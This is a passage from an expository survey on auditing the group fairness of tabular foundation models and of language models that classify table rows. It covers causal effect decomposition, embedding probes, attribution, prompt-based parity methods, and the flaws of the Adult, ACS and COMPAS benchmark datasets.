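The data alone do not determine these counterfactuals. Suppose that belonging to group A raises the chance of a degree from 30% to 60%. If everyone who would get a degree in group B would also get one in group A, the group affects whether 30% of people have a degree, and therefore affects their scores. If the two outcomes are instead independent for each person, 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of people would have a degree only in group A and 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% only in group B, so the group matters for 54%. Both accounts fit the same table, and in both the average effect on scores is 0.15. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes more generally that the finer-grained a causal measure is, the less likely it can be calculated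 from observational data alone.

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Averages over a group are easier to estimate, and an auditor can split them by cause. The Standard Fairness Model in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) sorts the columns into mediators, which the group affects, and confounders, which are associated with the group but not caused by it. The group can be linked to a score through a direct effect, an indirect effect that runs through the mediators, and a spurious effect that comes from the confounders.

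*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) gives formulas for all three. Written for an average score $S$, with group B as the baseline and $W$ for the mediators, they are:

$$\text{direct} = E[S_{A,\,W_B} \mid g] - E[S_B \mid g]$$

$$\text{indirect} = E[S_{B,\,W_A} \mid g] - E[S_B \mid g]$$

$$\text{spurious} = E[S_B \mid G = A] - E[S_B \mid G = B]$$

Here $S_{A,\,W_B}$ is the score a person would get as a member of group A if their mediators had the values they would take in group B. For people in group B, those are the recorded values, so the direct effect on a model's score is the average result of a flip test and can be computed without a causal graph.

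To separate the indirect effect from the spurious one, an auditor has to know which columns the group influences and usually has to assume that no unrecorded common cause is at work. In the degree example, the gap of 0.15 is an indirect effect if belonging to group A makes people more likely to get a degree. The same gap is spurious if group A simply lives closer to universities and the group itself has no influence on degrees. The table of groups, degrees and scores is identical in both cases.

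Effects can also offset each other. A worked example in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) has a direct effect of one sixth against female candidates, no indirect effect, and a spurious effect of one sixth in their favour. If these effects add up, the selection rates are equal and a demographic parity test would show no disparity.

Which effects count as unfair is a separate question. An employer might have a good reason to require a degree. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) adds the condition that a group's effect on predictions along such permitted paths should match its effect on the true outcome. In a lending example, if 70% of people with degrees and 20% of the others repay, scores of 0.7 and 0.2 meet this condition. If degree rates differ by 30 percentage points between two groups, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 would widen the gap between the groups' average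 scores from 0.15 to 0.24.

### How much the assumed graph matters

Ten columns can form about 4 × 10¹⁸ causal graphs, so nobody can check them all by hand. Valério and colleagues therefore run a causal discovery algorithm, which searches for graphs consistent with the data, on many resampled copies of a dataset. They repeat the fairness test for every graph the algorithm finds.

One experiment used 1,000 generated rows, each with a group and two other columns, and trained models on only those two columns. The table shows how many people who received a negative prediction from logistic regression would have received a positive one if they had been in the other group.

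| Assumption about the graph | Predictions that switch | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 0% to 60.0% |
| The other columns do not affect the group | 57.9% | 50.0% to 66.7% |
| The group does not affect the first column | 0.4% | 0% to 6.7% |

Every row used the same model, so an auditor could call it very unfair or almost perfectly fair depending on which arrows the audit allowed.

Valério and colleagues also trained models on the COMPAS court records without the race column. A flip test would find nothing in these models because there is no race column to flip. The researchers assumed that race, age and sex come before a person's criminal record and current charge. Under this assumption, changing white defendants to Black turned between 26.5% and 42.2% of predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, depending on the model.

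For boosted trees, the interval runs from 28.8% to 28.8%. It is this narrow because it mainly reflects uncertainty about the graph. The method also assumes linear equations and no hidden causes, and the interval does not account for the possibility that either assumption is wrong. For example, if the neighbourhood where someone grew up is associated with race and also affects arrests, part of the measured effect is spurious.

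### A model trained to remove causal effects

Robertson and colleagues trained FairPFN to make counterfactually fair predictions without needing a causal graph from the user. Each training example starts with a small random network that acts as a causal model. One of its inputs is a binary sensitive feature that nothing else influences. The network generates a table of data and labels, both of which the sensitive feature may affect. The researchers then cut every connection leading out of the sensitive feature and run the network again with the same random noise to produce a second set of labels without those effects.

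FairPFN reads context rows with the original labels, but its loss compares its predictions for the query rows with the second set:

$$L = -\log q_\theta(y_{\text{fair}} \mid x_{\text{query}}, D_{\text{biased}})$$

Training on about 1.5 million causal models took around three days on one consumer graphics card. At prediction time, the user only has to mark which column is sensitive.

Robertson and colleagues first tested FairPFN on six types of hand-built causal model, for which they knew the true counterfactuals. They generated 100 datasets of each type, each with 100 to 10,000 rows. FairPFN was on the accuracy-fairness frontier in 40% of the 600 datasets, even though some of its competitors had access to the true causal quantities. The effect of the sensitive feature on its predictions was usually close to zero, but it reached 0.2 in either direction on some datasets, mostly those with fewer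 than 250 rows. Where the original effect was strong, FairPFN sometimes overcorrected and favoured the disadvantaged group.

Averaging predictions over the flipped group column, a much simpler method than FairPFN, performed almost as well. The benchmark was the average of a model's predictions for a person's real row and true counterfactual row. The standard deviation of the difference from this benchmark was 0.15 for an uncorrected model, 0.07 for averaging over the flipped group column, and 0.06 for FairPFN.

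The tests on real data used race as the sensitive feature in the Adult dataset and in a dataset of about 30,000 law school applicants. The average effect of race on FairPFN's predictions was below 0.01 in both. For individual law school applicants, changing race moved the prediction by less than 0.05. For individuals in Adult, the largest change was under 0.2 according to the paper's main text, but 0.75 according to a caption in its appendix. In the law school data, FairPFN's predictions became more strongly correlated with sex, which the researchers had not marked as sensitive.

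The main objection to these results is that nobody knows the true causal graph of either real dataset. Robertson and colleagues drew a plausible graph for each, used software to fit equations to it, and generated the counterfactual rows from those equations. For the law school data, they added two arrows to Kusner and colleagues' graph, one from college grades to admission test scores and one from test scores to first-year grades. An effect below 0.01 therefore shows that the sensitive feature barely changes FairPFN's predictions under the assumed graph, which could be wrong.

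Pretraining cannot fully solve this problem. If two graphs fit a table equally well, as in the profiling and wealth cases of Hardt and colleagues, FairPFN's choice between them depends on which kinds of graph were common in its training. In all of those training graphs, nothing influenced the sensitive feature. In synthetic tests where something did, FairPFN reverted to behaving like an ordinary classifier.

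### Probing the network for the group

An auditor can also examine the network's internal values. A tabular foundation model turns each query row into an embedding, a list of numbers from which it calculates the prediction. The auditor can collect the embeddings of people whose group is known and train a second model, called a probe, to predict the group from them. An AUC of 0.5 on new people means that the probe predicts the group no better than chance.

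Kenfack and colleagues used probes to check whether FairTFM really suppresses information about the sensitive feature. For each pretraining table, they picked a random column to act as the sensitive feature and divided it into categories if it was continuous. FairTFM sees this feature in the context rows, but a placeholder replaces it in the query rows. The network has one output that predicts the label $y$ and another that predicts the sensitive feature $s$, with the combined loss

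$$L = \text{CE}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \cdot \text{CE}(\hat s, s)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the same loss that ordinary pretraining uses. Alone, it would train the network to encode the group. But a gradient reversal layer between the second output and the rest of the network multiplies the gradient passing back through it by −1. The second output therefore gets better at predicting the group while the rest of the network learns to make that harder. A larger $\lambda$ suppresses information about the group more strongly.

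The probes used income data for Alabama and averaged over gender, age and race:

| What the probe reads | AUC for the sensitive feature |
|---|---|
| Raw input columns | 0.783 |
| Embeddings of nanoTabPFN, a small ordinary model | 0.746 |
| Embeddings of FairTFM with $\lambda = 25$, the strongest setting | 0.542 |

NanoTabPFN had no access to the query rows' sensitive feature either, so its embeddings must have picked up the group from proxies. It has the same basic design, synthetic data and training budget as FairTFM, so the fairness training probably caused the difference. Suppression also removed some information about the label. At the milder setting of $\lambda = 0.7$, the AUC for predicting income was 0.805, compared with 0.823 for nanoTabPFN.

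Kenfack and colleagues call the probes linear but describe the probing model as XGBoost, which is not linear. A linear probe can easily miss information, such as the traces of the group that Correlation Remover left behind. If the probe was XGBoost, the AUC of 0.542 is stronger evidence than it would be from a linear probe, though another kind of probe might still do better.

### Probes that combine everyone

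Kenfack and colleagues define a fair embedding as one that contains no information about the group among people with the same label. They did not test this, because they ran their probes on people with different labels together. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that testing within each label and testing across labels can give different results. It studies embeddings of images, but its argument also applies to tables.

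If base rates differ, the label alone is a clue to the group. Someone who knows only who repaid can guess the group with an AUC of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_A - p_B|}{2}$$

which is 0.60 for base rates of 0.5 and 0.3. An embedding that reveals exactly who will repay, and nothing else, meets Kenfack and colleagues' definition but still gives an overall probe an AUC of 0.60. Getting below that requires hiding some of what predicts repayment.

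A probe run on everyone can also miss a sensitive feature that the embedding still encodes. He et al. removed the overall linear trace of chest tubes from embeddings of chest X-rays meant for detecting collapsed lungs. A probe trained on all patients then did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, but a probe could still detect who had a chest tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He et al. proved that when the label and the sensitive feature are associated, no embedding can hide the feature from linear probes both overall and within each label while keeping a linear signal for the label. An auditor should therefore also run the probe separately for people with each label.

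### Information that is present but unused

A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the group to make its prediction. For example, an embedding may contain weekly hours, which reveal the group, while the final step that calculates the score gives hours no weight. The probe's weights are fitted separately, so it can detect the group from numbers that do not affect the model's score.

A failed probe can be more informative. A decision is itself a clue to the group. If the model selects 50% of group A and 28% of group B, anyone who guesses that selected people belong to group A gets an AUC of 0.5 + 0.22/2 = 0.61. The best possible probe must do at least this well, because it can read everything that the decision depends on. So if AUC is the best probe's result,

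$$\text{demographic parity difference} \le 2 \times \text{AUC} - 1$$

The limit is about 0.08 for FairTFM's 0.542 and 0.49 for nanoTabPFN's 0.746, and a limit of 0.49 rules out almost nothing. A better probe would raise these limits. The published figures are averages over three sensitive features.

To find out whether the model uses the information a probe finds, researchers have to change that part of the embedding and see whether the prediction changes. An unchanged prediction does not prove that the model ignores the information. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026) studied six tabular foundation models and found that several of their layers do overlapping work. If researchers remove information about the group from one layer, another layer might supply it again.

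### Attribution to columns

Feature attribution divides a single prediction among the input columns. Shapley values, a common method, start from the average prediction and measure how much the prediction changes as each of the person's actual values replaces a typical one, averaged over every order in which the columns could be filled in. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) says that most earlier work on interpreting TabPFN used attribution of this general kind.

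Attribution has the same limitation as the flip test. In the degree example, with groups of equal size, the average score is 0.425. For a degree holder from group A, attribution assigns the whole difference from that average, +0.275, to the degree column and zero to the group column. This is correct about the model, but it does not show that degrees are twice as common in group A.

An auditor can also average these numbers within each group. The degree column contributes +0.075 on average in group A and −0.075 in group B, so it accounts for the whole gap of 0.15. The averages show which columns to investigate, but not whether those columns are legitimate reasons for a difference. If several columns carry the same information, the way the contribution is split between them may be somewhat arbitrary.

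### Attribution to context rows

An auditor of a tabular foundation model might also want to know which context rows produced a gap. The obvious method removes one row, runs the model again and repeats this for every row, which takes thousands of forward passes. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, replace this with an estimate from a single pass. They take the embeddings of all the rows, fit a simple linear model to them, and calculate how the linear model's error on a query row would change if a context row counted for slightly more. For context row $i$ and query row $q$, the influence is

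$$s_{iq} = (m_q^\top H^{-1} m_i)(r_q^\top r_i)$$

The first factor measures how similar the two embeddings $m$ are, using $H$ to correct for how the context embeddings vary. The second measures whether the linear model's errors $r$ on the two rows point the same way. A positive result means the context row helps the prediction.

TICDA took less than three seconds on average across 38 datasets. With 20% of the context labels corrupted, it ranked the wrong labels above the correct ones with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.89. With 40% corrupted, discarding up to half of the context rows made predictions more accurate than keeping them all.

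The TICDA paper does not test the method on a sensitive feature or a group gap, and it may not be well suited to either. Its strong results are for self-influence, a row's influence on itself, but an auditor would need a row's influence on other people's predictions. For TabICLv2, TICDA's scores for influence on others had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the results of removing rows, compared with 0.67 for self-influence. A gap also rarely depends on single rows. If 500 of 1,000 context rows from group A are for repaid loans, removing one repaid loan changes the group's repayment rate from 0.5000 to 0.4995.

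Finding biased labels would be difficult too. TICDA flags a label when the rest of the context does not support it. If managers gave nearly everyone in one group low ratings, those ratings would support one another, and TICDA might flag the few fair ones as errors.

### Studies of how the models compute

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (Biloš, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that TabPFNv2 behaves as if it takes a weighted vote among the context rows. At one late layer, it gives each row a weight for the query and mostly concentrates on a handful of rows. Adding up the rows' labels by weight gives probabilities with an average correlation of 0.89 with the model's own. When the researchers made all the weights equal, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what the model would get by always predicting the most common label.

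TabICLv2 reaches similar accuracy in a different way. It behaves as if, for each label, it averages the embeddings of the context rows with that label, then picks the label whose average is closest to the query. This rule was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the full model.

The voting result suggests that an auditor could try checking which rows TabPFNv2 gives the most weight for applicants from group B. If nearly all of those rows belong to group B, the model is in effect comparing group B applicants mainly with each other. However, Biloš and colleagues studied how the models predict labels, and the experiments described here did not compare groups of people.

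*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (Gupta, Sethi and Kumar, 2026) uses artificial arithmetic problems, where every step of the correct calculation is known. When TabPFNv2 was given rows generated by $z = ab + c$, probes could recover the product $ab$ from the middle layers, and could also recover the inputs from the part of the network that forms the answer. But in a related test, a probe did poorly on combined embeddings from many separate datasets, apparently because the model encodes the same quantity differently in each one. If the same is true of gender, an auditor will have to train a new probe for every set of context rows.

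Gupta, Kumar and colleagues switched off individual attention heads in TabPFN-2.5, the components that move information between columns, on two artificial problems. One head mattered two to five times as much as the others, but the layer where it mattered most was the first on one problem and nearly the last on the other. They also tried to steer the model by adding a fixed pattern to its embeddings, but a pattern calculated on one set of rows had almost no effect on new rows. This is one preliminary experiment, but it suggests that there may be no "gender direction" that a developer could find once and remove for every table.

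*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) reports correlational evidence that some single neurons respond to one concept. *ConceptTracer* (2026) describes an interactive tool for relating neurons to concepts that the user defines in advance. An auditor could enter race or gender as the concept, but a neuron that responds to gender might still have no effect on the prediction.

None of the interventions described here involved a sensitive feature, but the methods would apply fairly directly. A researcher could run TabPFN on ACSIncome with gender in the table, flip one person's gender, and copy the values at a single layer or attention head from the flipped run into the original run. If the prediction moved most of the way to its flipped value, that component would carry the direct effect of gender. To trace the effect of a proxy, the researcher would also have to change the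 proxy columns, and would again need a causal model to decide by how much.

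## Language models that read table rows

An organisation can also make predictions from a table by writing each row as text and giving it to a general-purpose language model such as GPT-5. The model needs few or no labelled rows because it has already learned a lot about income, credit and crime from its training text. That text also contains associations about men, women and ethnic groups, so the model can treat groups differently in ways the data in the table do not support.

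### From a row to a prediction

Software writes the row as text by listing its column names and values, for example "age: 41, sex: female, occupation: sales, hours per week: 40". Before the row, it puts a description of the task, such as predicting whether this person earns over \$50,000 a year, and the answers the model may give. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so the user can either let it write an answer or calculate a score from the probabilities of the two permitted answers. If "greater than 50K" has a probability of 0.12 and "less than or equal to 50K" has 0.48, the score is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.48) = 0.20.

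For language models, "zero-shot" means the prompt contains no labelled rows. In few-shot prompting, the user adds labelled rows, often 16 to 50, which serve the same purpose as context rows.

Using language models to read table rows is most attractive when labelled data are scarce. In the 2024 Amazon study *Improving LLM Group Fairness on Tabular Data via In-Context Learning*, Cherepanova, Lee and colleagues found that the small model Mistral 7B correctly classified 83% of people in the Adult dataset without any labelled rows in the prompt. CatBoost, fitted to 50 labelled rows with a fairness constraint, correctly classified 76%. The language model had some help, because the task description included a paragraph about typical high earners that the researchers had derived from training data.

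### Associations from outside the table

A numerical model pretrained on synthetic tables treats "sex" like any other column of codes, so renaming the column doesn't change its predictions. Without context rows, it has no basis for a prediction. A language model can predict without examples, and those predictions depend on what it learned from text.

Liu, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML*, measured this with GPT-3.5, a model that is now of historical interest. These are the shares of women and men in Adult whom it predicted to have high incomes:

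| What GPT-3.5 had to work with | Women | Men | Demographic parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.065 | 0.464 | 0.399 |
| 50 random examples | 0.082 | 0.339 | 0.257 |
| Fine-tuning on the whole training set | 0.079 | 0.269 | 0.190 |

In the dataset, roughly 11% of women and 30% of men have high incomes. The gap in GPT-3.5's zero-shot predictions was therefore about twice the real one, and it shrank towards the real one as the model got more data. GPT-3.5 had learned from text that men earned more, which was true in the 1994 census, but it exaggerated the difference.

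Without the sex column, the zero-shot gap fell from 0.399 to 0.287. Much of the gap remained, possibly because the table still had a "relationship" column, whose values include "husband" and "wife". In a similar test on COMPAS, removing the race column reduced the gap from 0.423 to 0.239.

### A language model and TabPFN on Adult

Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji compared TabPFN with LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023. With no fairness method, TabPFN had an accuracy of 85.7% on the Adult dataset and a demographic parity difference of 17.0 percentage points. LLaMA-2-13B had a lower accuracy, 76.0%, and a smaller demographic parity difference, 14.0 points. But its equal opportunity difference was larger, at 11.0 points compared with 8.8 for TabPFN.

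LLaMA-2's smaller gap in selection rates is not very impressive, because its accuracy on an ordinary sample of Adult is no better than that of a constant prediction. To have any gap, it must have predicted high incomes for some people, so those predictions were wrong about as often as they were right.

Fairness methods did not eliminate the difference in accuracy. GPT-3.5 had a gap of 6.6 points and an accuracy of 77.9% when its examples were chosen to favour the minority group. TabPFN with uncertain context rows did better on both measures, with a gap of 5.5 points and an accuracy of 82.1%. The researchers note that newer language models may do better.

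### Tests on newer models

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, provide some evidence on newer models. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-v3.2 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking on Adult and varied the labels and group mix of 16 example rows. The last four columns show demographic parity differences by race:

| Examples in the prompt | Average accuracy | GPT-5 | Gemini | DeepSeek | Qwen |
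|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.163 | 0.193 | 0.305 | 0.149 |
| Random | 0.83 | 0.141 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.130 |
| Equal groups, equal labels | 0.78 | 0.174 | 0.140 | 0.163 | 0.163 |
| Only the disadvantaged group, all with high incomes | 0.78 | 0.134 | 0.139 | 0.120 | 0.185 |
| Some labels flipped | 0.65 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.128 | 0.207 |

Conventional models without any fairness method had an average gap of 0.098 and an accuracy of 0.85. Their gap for sex was 0.18. The newer models still had larger gaps for sex when given no examples (zero-shot), ranging from 0.25 for Qwen to 0.45 for DeepSeek.

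Randomly chosen examples reduced the racial gap for all four models. Examples balanced by group and label gave a larger gap than random ones in every case. Some of these differences are only a few hundredths and may be due to chance, since each figure is an average of three runs.

Flipping the examples' labels is not a reliable way to reduce unequal treatment, because it lowers accuracy and can widen the gap between groups. Liu, Gautam and colleagues found that with GPT-3.5, flipped labels reduced the equal opportunity difference on Adult from 0.483 to 0.037. They took this as further evidence of bias inside the model. But accuracy also fell to 68% for women and 61% for men, worse than predicting a low income for everyone. As with Mitra, the small gap may only reflect poor predictions. In the newer tests, GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83% with random examples to 54% with flipped labels, and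 its gap grew.

Associations may also survive fine-tuning. On COMPAS, GPT-4o-mini had a zero-shot racial gap of 0.608, and Li and colleagues still measured a gap of 0.432 after fine-tuning it on the full training set, compared with 0.287 for conventional models. However, Qwen2.5-7B had a gap of only 0.229 after fine-tuning. Each language model was fine-tuned on a single split of the data.

### Prompts and examples chosen for parity

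The Amazon researchers tried to reduce gender gaps by changing only the prompt. In one method, a language model wrote an extra fairness instruction, received the resulting selection rates, and revised the instruction over 100 rounds. In another, the researchers picked examples that resembled the person being assessed and had the same gender, then varied the share of positive labels separately for women and men. Because they assumed no real labels were available, they used the model's zero-shot predictions as labels.

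They report the demographic parity ratio, for which 1 means parity. Each cell gives the accuracy on Adult, then the ratio:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Fairness instruction | Chosen examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.77, 0.78 | 0.77, 0.94 | 0.76, 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.83, 0.36 | 0.81, 0.55 | 0.80, 0.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.79, 0.51 | 0.78, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.91 |

Raising the share of positive examples for women raised women's selection rate, eventually above that of men. This did not work when the examples were chosen at random, perhaps because the model gives more weight to examples that resemble the person it is classifying.

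These results, all on models from before 2025, are probably too favourable. Cherepanova and colleagues chose among the candidate prompts partly by their demographic parity on the test set, so the winning prompt's ratio may be partly luck. Improving one fairness measure sometimes worsened another. On ACS income data, chosen examples raised Mistral 7B's demographic parity ratio from 0.86 to 0.99 but lowered its equalized odds ratio from 0.89 to 0.59.

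A third method had larger models predict for 40 people at once, compare the selection rates, and change some answers. This raised the ratio for a Claude Sonnet model on Adult from 0.50 to 0.98, while accuracy fell from 79% to 73%. With this method, an applicant's result can depend on who else is in the batch.

### Balanced test sets

Li and colleagues suspected that earlier studies of language models had reported small gaps because their test sets were balanced, with equal numbers of people from each group and with each label. They tested the same prompts on 512 people from the Adult dataset, chosen either to be balanced in this way or at random. Across nine prompting methods with GPT-4o-mini, the average demographic parity difference by sex was 0.074 on the balanced sets and 0.162 on the random ones.

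Most of this is expected, because balancing gives both groups a base rate of 0.5, which removes the part of the selection gap that comes from different base rates. The equal opportunity difference by sex barely changed (0.093 and 0.089). By race it rose from 0.090 to 0.172, but a random sample of 512 includes only about a dozen non-white high earners, so that increase may be noise.

The Adult comparison with LLaMA-2 could have the same problem. If LLaMA-2's figures came from a balanced test set, its 76% accuracy would be well above the 50% that a constant prediction would score, and neither its accuracy nor its gap would be comparable with TabPFN's.

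### When tabular models read text

The distinction between language models and tabular foundation models is becoming less clear. ContextTab already takes column names as input, and other designs may take job titles or a loan officer's notes. These models need to turn text into numbers, usually with an embedding from a language model, which gives similar numbers to words that appear in similar contexts.

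If the context rows include many nurses but no midwives, a model that reads job titles could apply what it learned about nurses to a midwife, which may well improve its prediction. But the model may treat the two words as similar partly because writers use both mostly about women, an association that would come from outside the lender's table. Free text can also be a strong proxy for traits such as gender, for instance if the notes call an applicant "she".

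More direct associations probably depend on the pretraining data. A model pretrained on real tables with their column names could have learned that a column called "sex" tends to predict one called "income". In the comparison by Tanna and colleagues, ContextTab had a smaller demographic parity difference than most of the other models, so reading column names does not necessarily widen gaps between groups. Running such a model on the same rows twice, first with the real names and then with meaningless ones, would test the effect of the names more directly.

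### Extra steps in an audit

An audit of a language model has to include the prompt, because the prompt affects the predictions. The Amazon study shows that instructions can nearly double a parity ratio when researchers design them to do that. It is much less clear how much neutral rewording changes a gap. Liu, Gautam and colleagues used one wording throughout and warn that others might give different results. An auditor can write several equivalent descriptions of the task, score the same people with each, and report the range of gaps.

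Column order needs to be handled the same way, because someone who sends a row to a language model usually gets the answer for only one order. None of the language model experiments described here measured the effect of column order.

Renaming can separate the meaning of a word from patterns in the data. The auditor swaps "male" and "female" in every row, including the examples. A numerical model's gap should hardly change, because the swap is only a new code. For a language model, call the part of the gap that follows the people $d$ and the part that follows the words $w$. If the two parts simply add up, then

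$$\text{gap with the true words} = d + w, \qquad \text{gap with the words swapped} = d - w$$

Gaps of 0.30 and 0.10 would give $d = 0.20$ and $w = 0.10$. An ordinary flip test changes only the query row, so it can't show whether an association was learned from the examples or in pretraining. When flipping gender, the auditor should also swap words such as "husband" and "wife", or many rows will be contradictory.

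The two versions of a person should go into separate prompts. *Few-Shot Fairness* (Chhikara, Vedula and colleagues, 2024), since updated with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Mistral Small, put both in the same prompt. Without a fairness instruction, the two versions got the same decision in 62% of zero-shot pairs on Adult. An instruction to treat them alike raised this to 99%. But the models could see both rows and repeat the answer, which they can't do when a real applicant appears alone.

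The study's group fairness results are weaker than they look. Chhikara and colleagues gave the models batches of 12 people, six from each group, and counted a batch as fair if the groups' selection rates differed by at most 0.2, or one person. Stating a fairness definition in the prompt raised the share of fair batches in all 72 comparisons, for example from 0.61 to 0.66 on the Adult dataset without examples. Selecting people by coin toss would also give 0.61, if gaps in either direction counted. Average accuracy without examples fell from 68% to about 58%, where guessing would get 50%.

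Repeated runs are necessary because many services generate each answer partly at random. For GPT-3.5 on Adult, the zero-shot gap had a standard deviation of only 0.003 over five runs. Changing the examples in the prompt can matter much more. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) tested small models without instruction training and found that racial gaps on Adult depended more on the method of selecting examples than on the model. An auditor who only repeats the same prompt could therefore report far too narrow a range.

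Public datasets such as Adult and COMPAS add another uncertainty, because their rows and labels may have been in the language model's pretraining data. Testing on an organisation's own unpublished records avoids this.

### Tables written by language models

Some organisations use language models to generate extra rows for small datasets. Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation* that a group's share of the generated rows rose roughly in line with its share of the examples the model was given, and that links between groups and outcomes carried over too.

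In one test on COMPAS, Recasens and colleagues replaced 30% of the 80 example rows shown to Mistral 7B with invented African-American reoffenders. The racial gap in outcomes among the rows it generated doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. A random forest trained on those rows had a demographic parity difference of 0.27 on real people, up from 0.05, while its F1 score fell only from 0.52 to 0.49. With another generator and 60% of the examples replaced, TabPFN's gap rose from 0.15 to 0.25 and its F1 score did not fall. The size of the effect on classifiers is uncertain, because a random forest's gap for that same generator rises from 0.12 to 0.29 in one of the paper's tables and falls from 0.52 to 0.41 in another. Still, TabPFN has no language-model associations of its own, and a lender could introduce them by filling its context with generated rows.

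## Why a result on one table may not hold on another

The developer of a tabular foundation model never sees most users' context rows, so it can only test the model on some tables and hope that the results carry over to others. Experiments with census data suggest that gaps between groups can change a lot even when the question and the columns stay the same.

### The same question with another cut-off

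The Adult dataset is used to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated it to the UCI repository in 1996 as a resource for comparing learning algorithms, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). By 2021 it had appeared in more than 300 papers on fairness.

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the Adult data to a 1994 US census survey and found that its \$50,000 income cut-off is an odd choice, because median income that year was \$26,000. An income of \$50,000 was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A model that predicts an income below \$50,000 for everyone is therefore right about 88% of the time for Black people and 89% for women.

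Differences in how common an outcome is distort comparisons of accuracy between groups. A logistic regression on Adult was more accurate than always guessing the most common outcome by about nine points in the whole population, but by less than four points among Black people and among women. Yet it was right for 91.4% of Black people and 92.7% of women, the two disadvantaged groups, compared with 85% of everyone.

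Ding and colleagues rebuilt a near copy of Adult from the original survey, with each person's actual income, so that they could try other cut-offs. They fitted boosted trees at cut-offs from \$6,000 to about \$70,000. Accuracy, the demographic parity difference and the equal opportunity difference all varied substantially with the cut-off. Enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy much more near \$25,000 than near \$50,000, so a method tested only on Adult can seem to lose less accuracy than it would with a cut-off at a more typical income.

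A made-up example shows how a cut-off can do this. Suppose incomes in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with centres half a standard deviation apart. If the cut-off is midway between the centres, 60% of one group and 40% of the other are above it, a base-rate gap of 0.20. If the cut-off is two standard deviations higher, the shares are 4.0% and 1.2%, and the gap is only 0.03. The people and the inequality between them are the same in both cases, yet the gap shrinks while the ratio between the groups becomes more unequal, falling from 0.67 to 0.30.

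### The same question in another state or year

Ding and colleagues created the ACS tasks to replace Adult. The American Community Survey goes to about 3.5 million households a year, and answering it is compulsory. Their folktables library offers each task for 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years, or 255 datasets per task. These are the national versions for 2018:

| Task | Who is included | People | Accuracy of a constant prediction | Accuracy of boosted trees |
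|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above \$50,000 | workers over 16 who earned at least \$100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Public health insurance | people under 65 with incomes below \$30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Same address as a year ago | people aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Has a job | people aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| Commute over 20 minutes | employed people over 16 | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

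The meaning of a gap between groups depends on the prediction task. Boosted trees can hardly predict who stayed at the same address, so a small gap on that task is weak evidence of fairness. Staying at the same address and commuting for longer than 20 minutes are also not benefits that anyone grants. An equal opportunity difference on those tasks therefore measures a difference in error rates between groups, but doesn't show that anyone was denied an opportunity.

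The filters that determine who is included in a task are also choices. Kenfack and colleagues, who used these tasks for most of their 132-task comparison, explain that the age limit in the address task makes the two outcomes more balanced, because most people in the full population do not move within a year. A different age range would change the base rates and probably the gaps between groups.

Ding and colleagues found large differences between states on the income task. One method, which transforms the data before training, cut the demographic parity difference by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Adjusting thresholds to reach parity lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in the rest, its accuracy and its demographic parity difference could each rise or fall. A model adjusted to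 reach parity in the state where it was trained could lose parity in other states.

Adjusting a single model for the whole country reduced the difference in selection rates between White and Black respondents from 17.7 percentage points to 0.3. There could still be gaps within states. If two states of the same size and racial make-up had gaps of 10 points in opposite directions, their combined gap would be zero.

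Results varied less over time than between places. Ding and colleagues trained a model on income data from 2014 and tested it on every year up to 2018. Its accuracy fell slightly, but its demographic parity difference stayed almost constant. This is mildly reassuring for a lender that keeps using old context rows, though the test is limited because it covered only four years, all in a growing economy.

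Results are harder to compare over a longer period. In the 1994 data, boosted trees identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black ones. That gap of 11.5 points compares with 14.8 points in the 2018 data. Ding and colleagues conclude that newer and larger datasets do not automatically reduce disparities, which seems right, but the two gaps do not establish a trend because they come from different surveys. The \$50,000 cut-off was also not adjusted for inflation, so about 24% of people were above it in 1994 and 37% in 2018. In addition, the 1994 test set probably included fewer than 200 Black high earners, which gives their rate a margin of error of about 7 points or more.

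### Weaknesses of the old favourites

Adult has other faults besides its cut-off. Its documentation is so thin that Ding and colleagues had to work out which survey it came from. One of its columns, "fnlwgt", is a weight that the Census Bureau calculated to make the sample representative, so a model that takes it as an input is using a by-product of the survey design rather than a fact about the person.

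COMPAS has the two problems described earlier: its labels record arrests, and a processing mistake by ProPublica inflates precision. The mistake affects any model tested on that version of the data, even a new one unrelated to the original score.

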